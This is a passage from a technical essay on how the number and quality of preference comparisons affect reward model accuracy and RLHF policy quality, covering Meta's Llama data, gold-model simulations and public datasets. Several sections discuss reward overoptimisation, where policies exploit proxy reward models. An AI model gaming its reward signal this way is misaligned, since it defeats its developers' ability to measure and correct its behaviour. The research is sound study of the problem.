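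The safety model gained slightly more from a similar idea. Training it to recognise unsafe responses as well as rank pairs raised its accuracy from 63.7% to 64.5%. The share of unsafe responses the model caught rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, an improvement that pairwise accuracy barely reflected.

A year later Meta removed the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains the change with the words "we observe diminishing improvements after data scaling". This means that the margin helped less as the data grew, not that more comparisons had stopped helping. One would expect the margin to help less, because annotators agree more often on clearly different responses, so with enough comparisons a reward model trained with the ordinary loss already learns to give such responses a large score gap.

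Meta also changed its data for Llama 3, training reward models only on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the rest. That left two ratings instead of four, so there were fewer degrees of preference for a margin to reflect. The discarded pairs included the near-ties that had made up a growing share of the Llama 2 batches, so Meta was now paying for many comparisons that it didn't use for training. For some prompts, annotators also edited the chosen response to improve it, which gave the reward model a ranking of three responses.

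Meta collected the Llama 3 comparisons over six rounds, sampling responses from the latest models and making prompts harder as the models improved. In each round it trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had kept so far, but used mainly the most recent batches to train the policy with direct preference optimisation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that 82% of the comparisons were in general English and 7% in coding, but its account of the preference data gives no total. It also has no new accuracy curve, so its data don't extend the Llama 2 measurements beyond 1.4 million comparisons.

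## Simulated annotators: what more comparisons do for the trained policy

Meta's claim that reward model accuracy carries over directly to the chat model is expensive to test with human judges. A researcher would have to train a policy for each amount of data and then ask people to compare the policies. Distinguishing a 51% win rate from a tie at two standard errors takes about 10,000 votes, and a full experiment needs dozens of such comparisons.

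Researchers avoid this cost by replacing the annotators with a gold reward model, a fixed model whose scores are treated as the true quality of a response. The gold model labels pairs of responses, and researchers use these labels to train a second reward model, called the proxy. They then optimise a policy against the proxy. Since the gold model can score any number of responses, they can use it to measure how much the policy really improved. Ziegler and colleagues used an early version of this method in 2019, with simulated sentiment labels.

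### 2022: little improvement below 2,000 comparisons

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They generated 100,000 comparisons and held out 10% for testing. The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise.

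The method judges responses by their gold score, even when the gold model prefers a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a small proxy picked the best of several responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses it picked the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 it picked an answer about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000 it picked an answer about potholes, which the experiment counts as an improvement because its gold score was higher, at 0.55.

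A gold model experiment therefore measures how well a proxy imitates the gold model, but not how well the gold model represents people. It would not have revealed the problem in OpenAI's 2019 summaries, where human annotators rewarded copying. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to be correlated, so another reward model may be easier for a proxy to imitate than a group of people.

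Optimising too hard against a proxy makes responses worse, so the results depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y from the new policy

where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of a response under the new and the original policy. For example, a policy that drops half of its old responses by probability and doubles the probability of the rest has a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-N sampling, in which the original policy writes N responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Its KL divergence is ln N − (N−1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 8.0 for N = 8,192.

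With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under best-of-N followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

The reward rises at first, peaks at α²/(4β) and then falls. Both constants changed smoothly with the proxy's number of parameters, so the researchers could predict the peak for a proxy of a given size. They found no such law for the number of comparisons. More data led to higher gold reward and less over-optimisation, but α and β varied irregularly.

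The paper doesn't explain this, but part of the reason is probably that proxies of every size did little better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and the average loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000. If the proxies' confidence matched how often they were right, their accuracy was at most 56% with 2,000 comparisons and 64% with 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave a loss of 0.684, so the proxies needed more data, not just more training steps. A curve that starts flat and then rises is hard to fit with one simple formula, and there are only 5.5 doublings between 2,000 comparisons and the full training set of 90,000.

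The threshold may not hold in other experiments. Larger proxies didn't pass it much earlier than small ones. This contradicted other results inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues say it could be an artefact of their set-up.

They also estimated what fresh comparisons might add. Under reinforcement learning the gold reward followed R = d(α − β ln d). Suppose a developer collects new comparisons and retrains the reward model k times, so that each round covers a distance of d/k, and that α and β stay the same throughout. Adding up the rounds gives

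R = k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Using k rounds adds β·d·ln k to the final reward, so going from two rounds to four adds as much as going from one to two. The researchers derived this but did not test it, and it must fail with enough rounds because the formula does not hold at very short distances.

### A limit on what M comparisons can achieve

The missing law for data size came four years later. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived that the highest achievable gold reward grows roughly as

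√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer permits.

Their simple mathematical model has a large stock of possible responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The original policy picks a suitable response without regard to reward, so its expected reward is μ. The new policy is trained on the results of M comparisons and may move away from the original by at most K. The proof puts two separate limits on the gain Δ, the new policy's expected reward minus μ.

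One limit comes from K alone. For a normal distribution, the average of e^(t(R−μ)) under the original policy is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for any positive t. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the original one. Setting f = t(R−μ) gives

tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, so Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

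The other limit comes from the data alone. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and reveal nothing about the rest, whose expected reward is still μ. The new policy therefore can't beat a rule that always picks the best of the compared responses that suit the prompt. Let Z be the amount by which that response exceeds μ, or 0 if none does. Then e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t(R−μ)) over the suitable compared responses. There are at most 2pM of these on average, so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

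Δ ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

which is smallest when it equals σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)). Both limits apply at once, so

Δ ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Suppose one response in a thousand suits any given prompt and K is 2. The first limit is then 2σ, and the second reaches it at about 3,200 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons can't raise the combined limit unless the developer lets the policy move further. With K = 4, the first limit is 2.8σ, and the second reaches it at about 27,000 comparisons.

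Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to the limit. Comparing every pair among √(2M) responses ranks them completely, and the policy can then pick the highest-ranked one that suits the prompt. For large M and K, this achieves at least 1/√2 of the maximum. With noisy labels, ranking the responses by the share of comparisons they won works almost as well once M is large enough.

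The formula suggests that developers let K grow with the logarithm of M. Under best-of-N, the KL divergence is about ln N − 1, so N, the number of responses to choose from, can grow in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula doesn't give the right starting value, because p has no obvious counterpart in a real dataset.

The model also leaves out the main reason for training a reward model, which is to score responses that nobody has compared. In the proof, a comparison gives no information about other responses, however similar. A real reward model learns features that carry over to new text, so the upper limit doesn't strictly apply to it. Experiments are needed to test whether √log M describes real reward models.

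### From 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, as the gold model. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a public chatbot comparison site and had a 4-billion-parameter language model write 600 responses to each. They paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt, using each response once. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

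The researchers increased the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, which raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. To test a proxy, they had it pick the best of N responses to each of 128 new prompts, for many values of N up to 8,192. They calculated the average gold reward of the chosen responses at each N and recorded the highest average. This is the reward a developer could achieve by choosing the best N. In practice, the developer has no gold model and may choose an N that is too small or too large.

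They then fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to ten points for each proxy. The table gives R², the share of the variation between points that each curve explains.

| Proxy and labels | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
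| 4 billion, exact labels (tilting) | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

In the last row, the researchers replaced best-of-N with tilting, which gives each response a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score. This imitates the result of ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they did not train a policy.

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. For the smallest proxy the two fit equally well, and with noisy labels log M fits slightly better. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but the difference in fit is small. Small differences are expected because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. If they agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise.

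The two formulas diverge only when extrapolated. The next table shows how much gold reward a tenfold increase in data adds, as a share of the total rise from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. This share doesn't depend on the fitted constants a and b.

| Increase in comparisons | √log M | log M |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 30,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 30,000 to 300,000 | 33% | 37% |
| 300,000 to 3 million | 30% | 37% |

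A developer who has 300,000 comparisons and buys 2.7 million more would gain a bit less than a third of the improvement from the first 300,000, or a bit more than a third if the log M formula is right. The curve has no plateau under either formula, and the choice between them would hardly affect the decision to buy.

Some of the rise at the low end of the curve may come from additional updates rather than additional data. Each update of the proxy's weights used 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed only one update. The researchers kept the data order and learning rate fixed, so the result is equivalent to testing one model at different points in a single pass through the data. The curve shows the effect of adding new prompts along with their comparisons. More comparisons for the same prompts would probably help less, because comparisons that share a prompt are correlated.

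### Labels with a third of the answers flipped

To make the noisy labels, Aouad and colleagues drew each winner at random with the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives for the two gold scores. This reversed 33.6% of the labels, so a perfect reward model would match 66.4% of them, which is the agreement ceiling. The formula that links the ceiling to the agreement rate implies that two simulated annotators would agree on between 55% and 66% of pairs. OpenAI's annotators agreed on 72% or 73%, so the simulated labels were noisier than real ones.

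The curve kept its shape despite the noise, although the fit was looser. This is encouraging for anyone who buys cheap labels, but the simulated errors are independent of one another, so they average out as the data grow, whereas habits that human annotators share do not. Aouad and colleagues propose testing human preferences and actual policy training next.

### Best-of-N rewards accuracy, reinforcement learning less so

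In these two simulations, more comparisons improved both the proxy and the responses. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with equal loss on held-out comparisons led to equal gold reward under best-of-1,000, whether the low loss came from more data or more parameters. If that is right, a developer can judge a reward model by its loss on held-out comparisons alone.

Experiments that compare many reward models support this for best-of-N. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested 113 reward models on finding the one correct response among four. Each model also picked the response it scored highest out of 16 for questions from seven other benchmarks. Across models, the correlation between test score and the quality of the picks was 0.87.

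The same paper used 17 reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with very low accuracy gave poor results, but the decent ones, with accuracy scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all produced policies that scored about the same, near 60. Several of the most accurate reward models produced worse policies than these because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts.

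*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had found a similar result on an earlier test set. More accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, and this relationship was stronger for best-of-N than for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, directly studied the effect of reward model data, using mathematics problems with answers marked right or wrong. More training data steadily improved best-of-N results. For a given amount of data, new problems helped more than extra solutions to the same ones.

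They didn't run reinforcement learning with the reward models from this data experiment, but they did with reward models of different sizes. A language model with 9 billion parameters averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks before PPO. Training it against a 9-billion-parameter reward model raised this to 52.3, and a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.5. On reasoning tasks, the gains from PPO were well below those from best-of-N with the same reward models. During training, the reward kept climbing while benchmark scores levelled off. Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 points for one with 200 billion.

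Best-of-N depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the score differences and on which responses the policy tends to write.

### Accurate reward models that train policies slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly. The speed depends on reward variance, which is how much the scores differ among responses that the policy is likely to write. Suppose three likely responses have scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 under one reward model and 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 under another. Both models rank the responses identically, so they are equally accurate. But the second changes the policy very little at each step, because each response scores close to the average. According to the theorem, the time needed to raise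 the reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. The second model's variance is 400 times smaller, which makes this minimum time about 7 times longer.

Multiplying all scores by a constant fixes the problem only if they are all compressed by the same factor. A reward model can also spread its scores widely over text the policy never writes while barely separating the policy's own responses. The researchers therefore put all their reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

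In their main experiment, they trained reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the policy and response pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. Another reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the gold labels. They also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on existing responses |
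|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on existing responses | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed gold scores raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training on one of the trained reward models gave a higher true reward than training on the gold scores themselves. But with longer training, the true reward of policies trained on imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and could fall. A more accurate reward model is harder for the policy to exploit, so accuracy matters more the longer a developer trains.

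Across six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation depends heavily on the squeezed model, which the researchers built to separate the two properties. Among the five ordinary reward models, variance and this accuracy rose together, so adding comparisons of the policy's own responses would probably have improved both.

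The third row shows that accuracy on an old test set can overstate accuracy on the policy's own outputs. A reward model trained only on existing pairs scored 76.2% on other existing pairs but 58.7% on what the policy wrote. Policies trained with reward models that had this pattern did poorly and tended to exploit them.

### Errors that do no harm

Some mistakes count against accuracy without hurting the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, showed mathematically that certain errors even speed up training. In the simplest version of their model, reinforcement learning raises or lowers a response's log-odds (roughly, its weight in the policy) at a rate of

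π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its score and V the policy's average score.

If a policy produces an excellent response, worth 1, with probability 1%, a mediocre one, worth 0.5, with probability 50%, and otherwise only responses worth 0, its average score is 0.26. The probability of the mediocre response then rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and that of the excellent one at only 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.007, so the policy first moves towards the mediocre response and can keep favoring it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response 0, the average drops to 0.01, and the mediocre response becomes less likely while the excellent one becomes more likely. The wrong score would still count as a mistake in measuring accuracy whenever a test pair compared the mediocre response with a worse one.

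Shang and colleagues then trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They also designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors on responses with below-average scores. This version usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation was also below 0.4.

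These weak correlations have limited relevance to buying comparisons. The 13 reward models differed in their base models, training data and methods, and any of these can change the variance of the scores or the kind of errors. A developer who adds comparisons to one fixed recipe changes much less. Gao and Aouad did something closer to this, and in their experiments more data improved the result. I expect accuracy to be a better guide within one recipe than between recipes, but neither experiment plots policy quality after reinforcement learning against accuracy.

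### Judges that kept improving on the test set

A more accurate version of the same reward model can still train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied reward models that generate a verdict on two stories instead of scoring each one. One of these models, with 4 billion parameters, generated its reasoning before its verdict. They saved copies of it during training and used each copy to train a policy. The copy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%, as measured by a 32-billion-parameter gold model.

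They also compared judges that reason first with judges that answer immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the immediate-answer judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. The two types learned by different methods, so the reasoning itself may not explain the difference. The gold model also answered immediately, which could have favoured judges of its own type. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the policy trained with an immediate-answer judge 42 times, which is indistinguishable from a tie.

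Large differences in accuracy still mattered. Before any training on story comparisons, the reasoning judge was about 60% accurate, and policies trained with that version reached a lower peak than those trained with the finished judge. The reversal involves a 3-point difference near the top of the accuracy range, about what a developer might hope to gain by doubling the data three more times.

*R-Align* (2026) suggests that accuracy can mislead with judges of this kind partly because a judge may pick the right response for a wrong reason, and that reason then shapes the policy. Accuracy only weakly predicted the quality of the trained policies, while a score that also accounted for the judge's reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one test set.

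### Choosing the test comparisons

How well a reward model's accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test set. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports on policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on the paper's own test set of culturally specific questions explained more than 60% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual test set, explained less than 10%.

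Nearly all of this evidence relies on automatic judges or benchmarks. For *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) instead trained policies with several reward models and put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous responses. Among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that people liked less. Many RewardBench pairs contain deliberately planted errors, which look little like the differences between two responses from the same policy. Frick and colleagues built their own test set from real votes and one model's repeated attempts at the same problem, so that the pairs resemble those a reward model scores during training.

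## Public datasets: small curated sets and millions of pairs

Few developers can collect a million comparisons as Meta did, so many train reward models on public datasets. The labels in these datasets come from human comparisons, language models, or votes on a web forum. Doubling the number of pairs can add several points of accuracy or none, depending on which pairs a developer adds and what the test set measures.

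### Four datasets at different sizes

In 2024 Shen and colleagues trained reward models on subsets of four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs each. The datasets were Anthropic's comparisons, the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, votes from Chatbot Arena and the safety dataset SafeRLHF. The base models were small and are now dated, and the largest was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose fastest on SafeRLHF, by an average of 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling of the training data, depending on the base model. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, compared with 10% to 25% of Anthropic's data. If final accuracy on SafeRLHF was 80%, about 4 points came from the last doubling, so the curve was still steep at 30,000 pairs. Models reached the 95% level sooner on the Chatbot Arena set, which was about the same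 size, so SafeRLHF's small size doesn't explain the difference.

More data helped much less on RewardBench, a public test of reward models that covers chat, safety and reasoning. Larger training sets usually didn't raise scores and sometimes lowered them. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat, Anthropic's data on reasoning and SafeRLHF on safety. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF beat 140,000 of Anthropic's. How closely the pairs matched the test probably explains this as much as the quality of the labels does.

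Choosing pairs with dissimilar responses had little effect on the larger reward models, perhaps because the researchers measured similarity with a text model of at most 33 million parameters. A model that small may have missed differences that a larger reward model can learn from.

### What wrong labels cost

Shen and colleagues tested how much label noise each dataset tolerates by swapping the preferred and rejected responses in some of the training pairs. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each reward model kept when they swapped 30% of the pairs.

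| Base model | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The paper calls all four datasets "extremely noise invariant", but it reports accuracy as a share of the original, which makes the losses look small. If a model's original accuracy was 70%, random guessing would keep 71% of it. Keeping 95% would mean losing 3.5 of the 20 points above chance, and keeping 78.9% would mean falling to about 55% accuracy.

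A loss of a few points roughly matches the data curves. By the 1/(2p−1)² rule for noisy labels, swapping 30% of the labels multiplies the number needed by 6.25, which is like discarding 84% of the data, or 2.6 doublings. At one to two points per doubling, that lowers accuracy by 2.6 to 5.3 points. The actual losses on UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena would be 3.2 to 5.3 points if accuracy started at 70%. A dataset can therefore look robust to wrong labels because its data curve is shallow.

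The drops on Anthropic's data were mostly larger than this rule predicts. The worst result came from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The chat version did much better, but Meta had already trained it on part of the dataset.

Swapped labels moved the predicted probabilities towards 50%, usually without crossing it, so accuracy changed little. This shift can reduce overconfidence. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, the average difference between predicted and actual probabilities on RewardBench fell from 18.3 to 8.6 points. But smaller score gaps can slow reinforcement learning, and accuracy doesn't measure that effect.

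### HelpSteer2-Preference: 7,118 pairs

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at the chip company NVIDIA concentrated on a small number of pairs in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five annotators independently judged each pair on a six-step scale with no option for a tie, and they could reject both responses as invalid.

For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another and averaged them. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which even these three were far apart. For example, if the judgements were −3, −1, 2 and 3, dropping −3 would still leave judgements that favour different responses. They also discarded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs, 6,766 of them for training.

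Agreement between annotators rose from 0.489 to 0.878 on a chance-corrected score with a maximum of 1. Much of that rise is automatic, because removing the judgements that disagree most always raises agreement. The higher score doesn't show that the remaining judgements are right.

The dataset also took more annotation than its size suggests. The discarded shares imply that the researchers started with about 10,000 pairs, so annotators made some 30,000 to 50,000 comparisons. Anthropic's first batch of helpfulness data had a similar number, 44,000.

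A reward model with 70 billion parameters trained on these pairs scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models on 1 October 2024, but it had first learned from the annotators' separate ratings of how helpful each response was. Training on preferences alone with the ordinary loss gave 91.5, and adding the margin term from Meta's Llama 2 didn't change the score. Multiplying each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, which is the same as counting strong preferences two or three times, raised it to 92.7.

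Much of this ability came from the base model, Llama 3.1, which scored 84.0 when asked which response was better, and training on the pairs added at least 7.5 points. Earlier work by the same group suggests that other public data would have added less. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, Llama 3 models trained on Anthropic's much larger dataset scored no higher than 60%, while one trained on the original HelpSteer2 ratings scored more than 80%.

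These results show that a few thousand pairs can be enough for a strong benchmark score. They don't show that repeated labelling was the best use of the annotators' time. Testing that would require training a second reward model on 30,000 to 50,000 different pairs with one label each. Evidence from other tasks favours spreading labels over more items.

### Skywork-Reward-V2: 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million

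Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tried to use nearly all the public data at once, but simply pooling it didn't work. They trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 popular datasets and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 on seven benchmarks, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. HelpSteer2 alone gave only 63.6, so a carefully built dataset can still be too small or too narrow.

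The researchers, at the company Skywork AI, then built a two-stage process to sort a pool of 40 million pairs. In the first stage, people checked some pairs and language models labelled others. This stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million pairs. Each round had four steps:

1. Annotators verified a set of pairs, using written guidelines for each pair.
2. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-verified ones.
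3. For each human-verified pair, they searched the unchecked pool for similar pairs. They took eight if the reward model had chosen the wrong response, and otherwise 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, where p was the probability it gave to the right one. A hesitant p of 0.6 led to four new pairs and a confident 0.9 to one.
4. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote. Their instructions included similar pairs that people had already verified.

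The second stage involved no people. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-verified pairs alone and used it to check the rest of the pool. They kept a pair if its existing label matched this model's choice and that of either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage. In total, 26 million pairs were kept.

Humans labeled only a small part of this dataset. According to the paper, fewer than 500,000 pairs were fully verified, which is under 2% of the total. The annotators' stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months implies even fewer, roughly 80,000 to 120,000. The other labels came with the public datasets or from language models, and the human labels were used to decide which of those to trust.

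### Raw pairs against filtered pairs

To test whether the filtering mattered, the researchers trained reward models after each round on all the pairs collected so far, filtered in different ways. They used an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. The starting set had 80,000 pairs before filtering. The table gives average benchmark scores.

| Training data | Start | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 8 |
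|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 71.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 73.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Going from 80,000 pairs to about a million is 3.6 doublings. Unfiltered data therefore added roughly 0.6 points per doubling, while data filtered with human guidance added about 2.2. Adding another 12 million unfiltered pairs produced a model that did not beat even the starting model. This comparison is stronger evidence that data quality matters than the HelpSteer2 result, because all the pairs came from the same pool. But the filter also improved from round to round, so the 2.2 points do not come only from adding more pairs.

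More data kept helping after the human work ended. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on all 26 million pairs, averages 86.1 on the six benchmarks used in the early experiments, 7 points more than after round 8. The data doubled at least 4.7 times in between, so each doubling added at most 1.5 points on average. This estimate is rough because the final model used a later version of the data, but it suggests that accuracy can grow roughly log-linearly with the number of AI-labelled pairs if the filter that selects them is good enough.

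The annotators could use search engines and language models, and had to use them for some checks, so the results can't be credited to human judgment alone. In a separate experiment, the same annotators labelled similar sets of pairs under three conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
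| Also a guideline and description for each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines and language models | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Collecting comparisons the ordinary way gave a gain of 0.4 points, less than the 0.6-point difference that could arise between the sets themselves. Most of the improvement came from helping annotators check facts and run code. About three quarters of the pairs had fairly objective answers, so the result may not hold for questions of taste.

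In a similar experiment, language models working alone raised the score by 0.1 points, and showing them human-verified examples added another 0.9. Even after eight rounds of filtering, the version without human guidance scored 5 points lower than the version with it. These experiments mostly used language models from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably judge better.

### WorldPM: 15 million pairs of forum answers

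In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team built 15 million human preference pairs without paid annotators. They took the pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's answers, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one.

Vote counts differ from direct comparisons because many people vote, but few of them carefully compare the two answers in a pair. Votes may also depend on when an answer appeared. Models trained on pairs that differed by one or two votes did about as well as models trained on pairs that differed by eleven or more.

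The source of the votes mattered more. Models trained on 800,000 pairs scored 84.4 on RewardBench when the pairs came from StackExchange, 77.0 when they came from Reddit, and 69.0 when they came from Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics forum did almost as well as one trained on the whole site.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters in a single pass over the 15 million pairs, then measured the loss on three kinds of test.

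| Kind of test | Example | Effect of more forum pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | spotting a planted error in a polished answer | loss fell steadily at every model size |
| Objective | picking the correct answer to a mathematics problem | loss fell consistently for the largest model, on some tests for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
| Subjective | predicting which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | loss soon stopped falling or began to rise |

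The subjective tests included votes from Chatbot Arena, judgements by trained annotators from HelpSteer2 and labels from GPT-4. Performance did not improve on any of them as training continued, whereas the curves from OpenAI and Anthropic rose log-linearly. But here the training labels came from forum users and the test labels from other people or an AI. On held-out StackExchange pairs, accuracy kept rising with both data and model size.

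Loss can also rise without accuracy falling. Suppose a reward model is right on 65% of pairs. If every score gap is 1, the loss is 0.66. If every gap grows to 2, the loss rises to 0.83, although the model makes the same choices. Growing confidence could explain a rising loss, but it can't explain everything, because more training still didn't help when Wang, Lin and colleagues rescaled the scores to fit each subjective test as well as possible.

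They suspect that the model and the test judges weigh style differently. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the held-out pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which people preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the second group then rose roughly log-linearly while accuracy on the first stayed about the same, so the model came to rely less on length, which makes it worse at predicting judges who favour length. Correcting the tests for length and formatting let the 72-billion-parameter model overtake the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but scores on those tests still didn't rise with more data, and the researchers leave open why.

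The number of training pairs at which gains stopped also varied with the judge. When the largest model picked the best of 256 responses, its picks' scores on AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, peaked at 600,000 pairs. On Arena-Hard, whose AI judge is instructed to value concise answers, scores rose until about 10 million pairs.

### Forum pairs as preparation

The forum data can still help with subjective judgements, even though the subjective curve is flat. Wang, Lin and colleagues continued training their models on three more conventional datasets and compared the results with those of models that had skipped the forum stage. The next table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes and on mathematics answers, corrected for length and formatting.

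| Further training data | Votes, no forum stage | Votes, with forum stage | Mathematics, no forum stage | Mathematics, with forum stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

The paper describes all three as human preference datasets, but an AI labelled UltraFeedback. On votes, the forum stage added 1.9 points with 7,000 further pairs, 1.8 with 100,000 and 0.8 with 800,000. On mathematics, it added 7.2, 5.4 and 3.7 points with the same numbers of pairs. The paper reports relative gains, so its "10%" on mathematics is the 7.2 points here. Forum pairs therefore helped most when there was little other data.

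Adding the forum stage before training on 7,000 pairs from HelpSteer2 closed more than half the gap in accuracy on votes between HelpSteer2 and the 800,000-pair dataset. The three datasets also differ in content and quality, so this doesn't give an exact number of saved comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model gained less, at 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6 points on votes, and not every benchmark improved.

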